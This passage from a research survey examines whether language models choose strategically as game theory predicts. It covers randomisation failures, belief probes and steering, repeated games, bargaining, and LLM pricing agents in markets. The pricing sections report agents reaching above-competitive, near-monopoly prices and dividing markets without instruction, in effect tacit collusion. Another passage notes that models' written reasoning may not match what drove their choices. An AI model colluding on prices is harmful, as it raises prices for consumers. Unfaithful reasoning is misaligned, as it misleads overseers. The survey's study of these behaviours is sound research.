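An opponent who knew these habits and responded perfectly would gain about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average against the top group of models and 0.13 against the weakest. These figures are calculated as if the model played the equilibrium everywhere else, so they leave out whatever an opponent could gain from its other mistakes. Calculating the full exploitability of the model's strategy would require knowing what it would do at every point in the game, including points it never reached in the tournament.

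The gains may be small partly because the cards are hidden. Harsanyi's interpretation of mixed strategies implies that a player who always bluffs with one weak hand and never with another can look random to an opponent who cannot see the player's cards. A model that follows a fixed rule in rock-paper-scissors has no hidden cards to make its play look random.

### Knowing the mix and playing it

Language models sample their words at random, so one might expect them to mix strategies automatically. Foster tested this with six models from 2026, using the game from Goeree and Holt's paper. In the version below, the row player wants to match the column player's choice and gets an especially large payoff from Top and Left. The row player's payoff comes first.

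| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time and the column player chooses Left one time in eight. Lowering the large prize from 8 to 2 would leave the row player's probability unchanged, because that probability only has to keep the column player indifferent. The column player would then choose Left half the time.

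When they reasoned before answering, the six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of their replies. Goeree and Holt's human subjects chose it 96 per cent of the time. When Foster lowered the prize to 2, the models nearly always picked whichever option came first, and Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Because Foster had varied the order of the options, the models chose Top about half the time, so their average looked like perfect mixing.

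Foster read 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5. In 45 of them, the model correctly calculated its own equilibrium probabilities before arguing for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) had already found that models could work out a mixed strategy without carrying it out. When nearly the same game was described slightly differently, the models were less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution and instead tried to guess what the other player was thinking.

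Foster also removed the opponent and told the models how likely each choice should be. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely action, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. Showing models their earlier choices made them balance their totals for each action. When the two actions should have been equally likely, all 48 of Gemma's sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each. Ten flips of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

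With a tool that returned random numbers, all six models closely matched the stated probabilities. In the game, however, they had to decide whether to use it. Gemma used it in 98 per cent of its decisions when the large prize was 2 but in only 7 per cent when it was 4 or 8. Nemotron used it often but with the wrong probabilities, choosing Left about 31 per cent of the time instead of the equilibrium 12.5 per cent.

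To estimate how much an opponent could gain from such habits, Foster used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's response and tested it on the other half. Against four of the models, the opponent earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff, even with the tool available. Foster found no clear gain against Claude Haiku or GPT-6 Luna.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do it by having the system make the random choice for the model. Its game is based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji, who beat a king's faster horses by changing the order in which he raced his own. An opponent who can predict the order can counter it, so the equilibrium is to pick an order at random. Weaker models chose predictably whatever the prompt. Stronger ones randomised more, especially when they were told that uniform random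 play was the equilibrium. Against weak opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising and exploited the opponents' patterns, which is sensible against a predictable player but makes the model predictable too.

### How much size and date explain

Newer models are clearly better at finding good actions in unfamiliar games. GENSTRAT provides the best evidence for this because all the models played from the same rulebooks. Size matters less than it might seem, since Gemma 4 31B has fewer than half as many parameters as the older Llama 3.3 70B but was 2.6 chips per game stronger. Nie et al. and Georgousis et al. tested models that were smaller or older than GENSTRAT's top models, so those models' failures do not show that current frontier models rely on recall.

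Part of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tests. Nie and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, whereas the leading models in GENSTRAT could reason first. More reasoning raised winnings in all four model families that Shadarevian and colleagues tested, but the gain was statistically clear in only one. The scoring also differs, so the same predictable player could look perfect in one study and fail in the other. In the game with Top and Bottom, a player who always chooses Top breaks even against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, but no pair of pure strategies that includes Top would pass Nie and colleagues' exploitability test.

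The failure to randomise is harder to attribute to size or date. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model in GENSTRAT and still almost always repeated its answer. In Foster's experiment, reasoning made the open models more predictable when they had to follow stated probabilities. Foster recommends that anyone delegating such decisions to a model prescribe the probabilities where they are known and supply a source of random numbers.

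## Do AI models choose by forming beliefs and responding to them?

Equilibrium theory divides a choice into three steps. A player forms a belief about what the others will do, works out what each action would earn given that belief, and picks the one that earns the most. An agent can also choose well without following these steps. Regret matching, for example, needs only a record of what each action would have earned. To find out whether a model follows the three steps, researchers have to study what happens between the prompt and the choice.

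Some philosophers would say that this search is unnecessary. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes a view on which a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Like the as-if defence of equilibrium, this view leaves open how a model reasons.

### Reading beliefs from activations

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, searched the activations of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, for beliefs about three kinds of game:

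- repeated games with two actions per player and random payoffs, against an opponent who chooses A with a fixed probability that the model does not know
- a three-player version of poker with a 20-card deck, one hidden card each and up to three rounds of betting
- The Chameleon, a party game in which three of the four players know a secret word, the fourth pretends to know it, and each gives a one-word clue

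The researchers prompted the models to reply with only an action. They recorded the activations just before the reply and fed them to a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They set the weights using games in which they knew the hidden quantity, such as the opponent's actual probability of choosing A, and tested the probe on new games. They also asked the models to state the same quantities in words.

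The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five hidden quantities: the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the player who did not know the word. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

This comparison favours the probes. In the two-action games, each probe learned from about 2,600 labelled examples, while the models received none. The result shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the models hold a belief they fail to report. By contrast, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* looks for beliefs that account for a model's actions, and finds that the model's stated probabilities measure those beliefs fairly well, especially in highly capable models.

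### Is the probe doing the inference?

The activations might contain little more than a copy of the prompt, in which case the probe itself would be computing the answer. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained another linear formula directly on the payoffs and the history of play, and compared it with the probe for Llama. The formula estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe, which is unsurprising because the share of As so far is already a good estimate. But it predicted the Nash equilibrium no better than chance, while the probe did much better.

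The equilibrium is out of reach for a linear formula because calculating it involves division. If the row player's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and the equilibrium is mixed, the probability of Top is

p = (d − c) / (a − b − c + d).

This ratio is 3/7 in the earlier zero-sum game with payoffs of 3, −1, −2 and 1. No weighted sum of the four payoffs equals the ratio in every game, so the network must have done part of the calculation.

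The check does not prove that the network represents the equilibrium. The network's layers compute many complicated functions of the prompt, and a probe might combine these into the equilibrium even if the network itself does not. A second test makes this less likely for another hidden quantity, the opponent's type. In some games, the prompt gave two strategies that the opponent might be using, and the model had to infer which. The researchers measured how much the activations would shorten a message stating the opponent's type, penalizing probes that needed more examples to become accurate. Early layers did not shorten the message, but the best layers of Llama and Qwen shortened it by a factor of more than 1.8. The opponent's type therefore becomes easy to read from the activations only after considerable processing, as one would expect if the model infers it.

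### Beliefs that stop keeping up

Bayes' rule determines how a belief about the opponent's type should change. In one of the prompts, the first type chooses A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A the opponent plays should therefore multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and each B by 0.37/0.72, or about 0.51.

Sobotka and colleagues compared these correct changes with the changes in the probes' estimates. In the early rounds the two were closely correlated, and Llama's estimates moved by about the right amount. By round 10 the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value, and Llama was reacting too little to new evidence. In poker and The Chameleon, the same decline took only three turns. One possible cause is uneven memory, since the probes could recover the opponent's first and latest actions from Llama's activations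 more easily than those in between.

This makes it hard to apply the learning theorems of Kalai and Lehrer or Kang to such models. In those theorems, players come close to equilibrium because they keep updating until their forecasts are accurate. A model whose updates fade after ten rounds may stop learning before then.

The estimates also became less accurate when the inference had more parts. The probes for the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75 per cent of the time in the simplest version. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type used different strategies in "red" and "blue" rounds, and was sometimes close to chance when the model had to derive the strategies from payoff tables. In that last version, Llama still chose a best response 94 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that it chose well without identifying the opponent. The opponent was playing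 an equilibrium strategy, and if that strategy is mixed, both of the model's actions are best responses.

### From belief to action

A model that responds to its beliefs should choose the best action given those beliefs. In the two-action games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each probe's estimate and found that always playing it would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games. Llama achieved 34 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and following the probe would have achieved 96 per cent of the remaining improvement.

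The 95 per cent figure may overstate how uniform the failure was. The researchers scored the probabilities a model gave to both actions, so a model that gave the better action a 99 per cent chance would still count as having something to gain. However, they reached the same conclusion when they scored only the model's most likely action, and Llama's 34 per cent figure shows that its losses were large.

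Some of these losses are unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. When the payoffs are independent random numbers, half of all two-action games have one action that is better whatever the opponent does. If following the probe helped in 95 per cent of games, it must have helped in at least nine-tenths of these. In those games the models gave some probability to an action they could have rejected by comparing the payoffs, which is a failure of evaluation. Llama also favoured actions labelled A. It often gave the best response to the probe's estimate a probability above 0.9 when that action was called A, but usually a much lower probability when it was called B. Reversing the order of the options did not remove this preference.

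To test whether the estimates influence choices, the researchers altered them using a technique called steering, which adds the probe's weights to the activations. For example, they pushed the model towards believing that an opponent held a higher card, then checked whether its action probabilities moved closer to what they would be if the opponent really held such a card. In the two-action games, steering towards a different opponent strategy had the intended effect in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss had the intended effect in only about 50 per cent of trials. Steering also failed in The Chameleon, where it relied on the cruder method of reading the secret word. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices much more than steering did, but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

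A network may not use information that a researcher can decode from it. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the estimate is in a form that later parts of the network can read directly, so a model that does not use it is failing to turn available information into good actions. This supports their claim that the models could play better, but not the idea that they choose by responding to beliefs, because an estimate that hardly affects the choice does not have the role of a belief in equilibrium theory. The weak effect of steering could also mean that the probe found only part of what the model uses.

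### Testing the steps from outside

Researchers can also separate the steps without examining the model's internals, by supplying the belief and checking the response. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, did this with eight models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of their games was a six-by-six payoff table with no story, in which both players always receive the same payoff. If the column player will choose K, the row player's best response is B. The column player's best response to B is O, and further best responses lead to E, then to M and A, where both players get 96 and neither gains by changing. A chain that starts from L instead ends at F and P, where each gets 94.

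When given a belief, most of the models could reason from it through many steps of this kind. Their mistakes in the guessing game were largely arithmetic errors. When they had to form their own beliefs, those beliefs depended on the opponent. In the two-thirds guessing game, o3 typically reasoned two steps ahead against people but played the equilibrium against language models or experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking typically used two steps against people and four against language models. In a related game, it explained that it expected other language models to reason three or four steps, so it went one step further.

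A model that recalled one standard answer would not vary it in this way, so the results are evidence, though not conclusive, that beliefs about the opponent affect the choice. A model could instead have learned to associate the word "expert" with the equilibrium answer without working out what an expert would do.

Beliefs alone did not determine the choice in a game where two players each request an amount from 11 to 20. Both receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. In equilibrium, players request 20 with probability 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Against this mix, each of these six requests earns 20 on average. For example, a request for 19 earns 19 + 20 × 0.05 = 20.

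A player who expects the equilibrium mix therefore has six equally good options. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that models often settled on one or two of them by a rule of thumb, such as taking the lowest or highest number in the range. In one reply, o3-mini worked out the range and chose 15 because it was the lowest. Different models used different rules, and raising the temperature, which makes output more random, hardly changed their choices. The theory explains how such a model narrows its options but not how it makes the final choice. An opponent who knew that a model always requests 15 could also exploit the rule by requesting 14 and getting 34.

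### An apparent failure to respond

Zhang and Sarkar, whose games separate levels of reasoning, also compared the opponent's action that each model predicted in its reasoning with the action the model chose. The two matched closely when the prompt described the opponent, but diverged more often when the model had to infer the opponent's level from noisy past choices.

One of these mismatches may be good reasoning. In the game where players request 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent, the models correctly identified an opponent who usually requests 52. The best response to 52 is 50, which pays 74. But the models requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar count as a failure to act on a correct belief.

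However, the formula that generated the opponent's past choices makes the opponent request 52 only about 76 per cent of the time. If the opponent keeps playing that way, requesting 50 earns about 68 on average (50 + 24 × 0.76), while requesting 70 earns 70 for certain. The models' choices were close to the best response to the opponent they had seen. The scoring compared their choices with a single expected action, although in equilibrium theory a belief is a probability distribution over actions.

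### Whether written reasoning causes the choice

Both of these studies rely partly on what models write before they answer, and a model may write an explanation that did not produce its choice. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli acknowledge this, though they found that asking for written reasoning changed the models' apparent depth of reasoning only slightly. In their request game, DeepSeek-V3 mentioned Nash in 466 of 500 replies but chose a number outside the equilibrium range in 363 of those. It may sometimes have mentioned the equilibrium only to reject it, but the mention alone does not show that the model was using the concept.

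In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. They interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence and measured the probabilities it gave to each possible opponent and each action. The table shows how these probabilities changed between the start and end of the reasoning.

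| Opponent | Correct identification (%) | Average probability of best action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 → 88 | 27 → 83 |
| Always defects | 91 → 96 | 34 → 94 |
| Chooses at random | 0 → 26 | 32 → 87 |
| Defects for ever after one defection | 10 → 21 | 41 → 88 |
| Tit for tat | 49 → 51 | 71 → 35 |

The belief usually settled before the action. Against an opponent who always cooperated, the belief reached its final value about 40 per cent of the way through the reasoning, while the action typically settled only at 98 per cent. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. This is the order that equilibrium theory describes, but the model may have been following its instructions, which were to think about what its opponent was likely to do and then about its own best action.

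The table also shows that the model sometimes played well without a correct belief about its opponent. It rarely recognised the random opponent, but it defected when unsure, which is the best response to random play. Against tit for tat, reasoning made its play worse. Once both players had been defecting for several rounds, tit for tat looked like an opponent who always defects, so the model formed that mistaken belief and responded to it. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where it misidentified tit for tat, it had favoured the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

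Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether the sentences mattered by deleting them one at a time. Removing some sentences substantially changed the model's predictions for later parts of the reasoning. But the written reasoning was incomplete. Using a method that translates activations into the words a model is inclined to produce, they found words related to exploitation in many rounds where the written reasoning never mentioned it. They did not alter these activations, so how the activations affected the choice is unknown.

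### What a frontier test would have to show

The models whose internals researchers have examined in these experiments are much weaker than the leading ones. Sobotka and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only through their answers. For GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, playing the best response to its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of two-action games, but in 28.1 per cent of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Their stated beliefs still drifted from Bayes' rule over long games, but more slowly. The open models may therefore show a large gap between belief and action partly because they had to answer without reasoning first.

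Tests of a model's stated beliefs cannot prove that it used those beliefs to make its decisions. Yamin and colleagues proved that a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions if two conditions hold. First, the decisions must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the stated probabilities provide. Every model in their medical tests failed this condition. Second, as the stated probability of an outcome rises, the model must shift towards actions that are better if that outcome occurs. Models clearly did so in 9 of 16 combinations of model and task. Even a model that met both conditions might have reached its decisions in another way or deliberately misreported its beliefs.

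A convincing test must intervene inside a frontier model to change its belief about the other player, and show that its choice changes as the payoffs require. With a closed model, only the developer or someone with similar access could do this. In the coordination game where matching on A pays 2 and matching on B pays 1, a player should choose B only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to choose it. Raising the model's estimate of that probability from 60 to 70 per cent should switch its choice from A to B. If both matches paid the same, the model should choose B at either estimate. In a game where the players gain by choosing differently, raising the estimate should make B less attractive. An intervention that made the model more likely to answer B in all three games would be changing the answer directly rather than through a belief about the other player.

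The experimenter would also have to vary the payoffs while keeping the opponent's behaviour fixed. The model's estimate of what the opponent will do should then stay the same while its preferred action changes. The games should be new to the model and have no action that is best against every opponent, since a model can choose such an action without any belief about its opponent. For a model that reasons in writing, the experimenter could replace the sentence that states the belief and see whether the activations and the final action change to match. If they did so only when the model wrote out its reasoning, the written text would be part of how it chooses.

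## Can equilibrium predict repeated play, bargaining and prices?

Equilibrium could predict agents' behavior even if they do not choose by forming beliefs and acting on them. Its predictive record is best in markets, where profits give firms a measurable payoff and rivals take customers from a firm that prices badly. But firms usually face the same rivals for years, and most repeated games have many equilibria, so equilibrium alone may not predict which prices firms will set.

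### The folk theorem

The main result about repeated games is the folk theorem, which applies to games with no known last round. Each player has a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A low δ can reflect impatience or a low chance of another round. According to the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any achievable average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff.

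In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if another round is at least as likely as not. The discount factor gives the same threshold. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

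3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), hence 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ and δ ≥ 1/2.

Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment is shorter. If the players return to cooperation after three rounds of mutual defection, δ must be at least 0.54, and after two rounds, at least 0.62. One round is never enough, because the defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, when payoffs are discounted.

Equilibria can also be very unequal. For example, the column player might always cooperate while the row player cooperates only in odd rounds, much like the arrangement that readable programs could enforce. The same threat of permanent retaliation makes this an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.84.

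Cooperation between two agents neither confirms nor refutes equilibrium. Patient players can be in equilibrium whether they cooperate always, sometimes or never, and agents can also cooperate without being in equilibrium. For example, two programs that cooperate unconditionally are not in equilibrium, because either program's owner could gain by switching to defection. As long as neither defects, they behave exactly like two programs that would retaliate, so an experimenter has to force a defection and watch the response to tell the pairs apart. Kang proves that certain learning agents approach an equilibrium of the repeated game, but not which one, so the theorem does not predict whether they will cooperate.

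The prediction is sharper when both players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't affect what happens next, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. But David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that this prediction depends on what the players believe about each other. If each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit for tat, rational players may cooperate until near the end of a long game.

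### Ten rounds with older models

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models on ten-round games. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 0.

GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after a single defection it defected for the rest of the game, even against a program that defected only in the first round. Akata and colleagues point out that constant defection is the equilibrium strategy when players know how many rounds there are. But GPT-4 did not follow that strategy when it opened with cooperation, and it did not change its play in the last round. It also did not respond to changes in the chance of another round. With these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if that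 chance is at least 40 per cent, so a player reasoning about the future should have played differently when the chance was low than when it was high.

GPT-4's play did depend on what the prompt revealed about the opponent. When the researchers explained that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which is the best response to an opponent that never retaliates. When they mentioned that the opponent sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again.

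GPT-4 did worse in Battle of the Sexes, where the players earned 10 and 7 points for matching on one option, 7 and 10 for matching on the other, and nothing for a mismatch. People often take turns in this game, which is an equilibrium because matching is a best response in every round. Against a program that took turns, GPT-4 always chose its own favourite, averaging 5 points a round instead of 8.5. Holding out can be worthwhile if the other player eventually gives in, but this program kept taking turns. GPT-4 could predict the program's choices correctly from the fifth round onwards, and it began taking turns when the researchers had it predict the program's choice before making its own.

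These results describe particular models more than language models in general. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three models cooperated more than people did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Cooperation where one round predicts competition

Newer models can also cooperate in a simple market. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro play a version of Cournot's game, in which each firm chooses a quantity and the price falls as total output rises. In one of their examples, a firm that produces x earns x × (15 − total output). With two firms, the one-round Nash equilibrium is for each to produce 5 and earn 25. If both cut production to 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could then earn about 31.6 by raising its output to 5.6.

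Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. In a repeated game, both agents started with an output of 5. One cut to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75.

Yao and colleagues attribute this to fairness, which the agents mentioned often in their written reasoning. They model each agent as maximising its own profit plus θ times the other agents' profits, minus a penalty for differences in output. When the first agent produced 4 and the other 5, the first could have produced slightly more and gained 2 in profit for every 5 the other lost. Its choice therefore fits θ = 2/5. By the fifth round θ had reached 1, as if each agent cared equally about both profits.

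But θ fell to 0 when the researchers made the opponent overproduce, returned to 1 after the opponent made amends, and fell again as the last round approached. In that round, one agent produced 5.25, the best response to an output of 4.5. An agent that cared about its rival's profit would have no reason to stop caring in the last round. The pattern is closer to that of a selfish player that cooperates as long as it expects cooperation in return, which Kreps's result allows in equilibrium.

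The prompts also influenced how the agents played. In a companion game, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. The researchers told them in the prompt that everyone would gain if all bids fell, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Agents that did so were following a strategy the researchers had supplied. When the researchers asked agents only to maximise their total profit over many rounds, the agents changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

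### Prices between competition and monopoly

Economists have studied repeated play by machines most closely in pricing, because firms already let software set prices. They compare the resulting prices with the Nash equilibrium of a single round, which is the competitive level, and with the price a monopolist who owned all the firms would charge. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that programs using Q-learning, a simple learning method, could reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models, and its 2026 revision added a more recent model.

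In the main experiment, two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, but did not know the demand formula or that its rival was a machine. The agents could not send messages. Every prompt set high long-run profits as the goal. One version, here called the profit prompt, repeated that goal, while the undercutting prompt added that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales.

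GPT-4 set prices above the competitive level under both prompts. Under the profit prompt, its profits were close to a monopolist's, although its prices sometimes rose above the monopoly level. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds, with a production cost of 1 per unit.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
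| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, earlier profits preferred | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-5.2's average price was about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but its profit was only 43 per cent of the way.

Repeated-game theory is consistent with all these prices. If both firms charge the monopoly price, the demand formula implies that either could raise its profit to about 41 for one round by cutting its price to 1.66. If the other firm then charged the competitive price permanently, profits would fall to 22.3. The firm that cut its price would therefore gain about 7 once and lose more than 11 in every later round, so the monopoly price is an equilibrium for any δ above about 0.39. This threshold also makes the third row of the table hard to interpret. Firms that are impatient enough should stop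 charging high prices, but the prompt specified only that earlier profits were better, not by how much, and a firm with a δ of 0.5 would still have reason to keep its price high.

Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern in auctions where two bidders value an item equally and the winner pays their own bid. In the one-round equilibrium, both bid the full value and make no profit. GPT-4 agents made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value when told in the prompt that lower bids cost less, but only 0.6 per cent when told that higher bids win more often.

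### Threats or incomplete learning

High prices are equilibrium behaviour if each firm keeps its price up because the other would punish a cut, but not if a firm could gain by cutting its price and has never discovered this.

Q-learning can fail in this way. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price, given what happened recently. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates only the estimate for the price it charged. Suppose it tries a low price while its rival is trying an even lower one. It records a poor profit, and if it then stops experimenting, it never learns how well the low price would do against a rival charging a high price.

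Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over several rounds, which supports the punishment explanation. Research by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes in 2023 supports a different explanation, incomplete learning. Fish and colleagues report that Asker's team found the outcome could change substantially when programs were built to know that lower prices increase sales. This knowledge helps a program judge prices it has not tried, and should matter less if threats of punishment keep prices high.

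There may be other explanations. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in 2025 that near-monopoly prices can arise in equilibrium between pricing algorithms that make no threats. If one firm uses an algorithm that guarantees low regret, the other can profit by keeping its own price high, because the algorithm then raises its price too.

When asked, GPT-4 answered that lower prices sell more, even with the prompt that did not mention it. Fish and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that the agents set prices to avoid retaliation. Each agent wrote a plan for its next round, so the researchers could return to an earlier round, replace the plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and run the round again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Plans to avoid price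 wars can therefore raise prices, but the effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

The researchers also measured how agents reacted to each other's prices. With the profit prompt, an agent whose rival had cut its price by 0.10 charged about 0.01 less in the next round, and this reaction roughly halved with each further round. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the reaction is too weak to keep prices at the monopoly level. At that level, a small price cut raises one firm's profit by as much as it lowers the other's, since otherwise a monopolist could earn more by changing the price. The other firm's price cuts in later rounds must therefore add up to at least the original cut to make it unprofitable. After a cut of 0.10, the measured reactions add up to about 0.02, a fifth of what is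 needed.

Agents may react more strongly to a sudden large cut than to the ordinary price changes behind these averages. They may also wrongly expect a large cut to start a price war. Like Kalai and Lehrer's players, an agent that never makes such a cut cannot find out that its expectation is wrong. Each agent would then be choosing the best price given its beliefs, but the prices would not be a Nash equilibrium. An experimenter could check by forcing a large cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, and measuring whether it raised or lowered the profit of the firm that made it.

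### Choosing among equilibria

Firms that keep prices high also have to settle on one of many possible arrangements. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided up the market, although each good could have gone to a different firm. Payoffs alone often do not determine such choices, so players need shared cues, which Schelling called focal points. For example, if two people win a prize only by naming the same number from 1 to 100, every match is equally good, but they often choose 1, 50 or 100.

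In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models share such focal points with one another and with people. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants either picked any answer, guessed what another person would pick, or tried to match another person's answer. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. If seven out of ten participants choose one answer and three choose another, the score is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 53 per cent.

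The main comparison used seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-oss-120B. When asked only to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. This is weak evidence of strategic skill, because the task gave no reason to coordinate and the models may just have had similar default answers. When asked to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the models favoured central options and people used other cues.

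More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists, so players did not all see the same first option. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to people worked much better and brought them to or above human performance. The models evidently had the knowledge but did not use it unprompted. Models from the same family also matched each other's answers more often, as one would expect of near-copies.

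In another of their games, two players each decide which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Every division they agree on is an equilibrium, so ten disks allow 1,024 such equilibria. Aharon and colleagues paired two models with the recorded choices of human players. With the basic prompt, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B both averaged about 28.5 points, but the human players averaged only 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. The larger model coordinated better, which can't be seen from the models' own scores.

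### Bargaining

Bargaining seems to have the same problem, since two people can divide a sum in many ways that both prefer to no deal. Ariel Rubinstein, who later wrote about the absent-minded driver, found a model in 1982 with only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1, and each rejection delays the deal by a round. If both have the discount factor δ and the proposer's share is x, a player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer and can get x in the next round, which is worth δx now. The current proposer must therefore offer δx and can keep the rest:

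x = 1 − δx, hence x = 1/(1 + δ).

When δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 per cent, and the other player accepts at once because they would gain nothing by waiting. *Information Bargaining* (2025) also covers players with different discount factors, where the proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). A proposer with a δ of 0.9 gets 71 per cent from an opponent with 0.8, but a proposer with 0.8 gets only 36 per cent from an opponent with 0.9.

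The theory therefore predicts that more patient players get more and that players agree without delay. Some evidence from human bargaining supports the first prediction. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that more patient buyers got lower prices.

Both predictions change if there is only one offer. In the ultimatum game, a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer keeps almost everything. People usually offer 40 to 50 per cent. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to propose how to divide sums from 10 to 10,000 dollars.

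| Model | Average offer (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 |

GPT-5 mini's offers are closest to the equilibrium, but they don't necessarily earn the most. People often reject low offers, and offering 40 per cent to such a responder can earn more than offering 7.5 per cent. Offers above half are much harder to justify as a way of earning money, since responders would rarely refuse an equal split.

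The averages also hide how much the description of the players mattered. When dividing 10 dollars with another AI, Llama 3.3 gave away nearly everything when playing for itself, but only about 10 per cent when advising a person. Four of the six models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger, although in the theory the size of the sum makes no difference.

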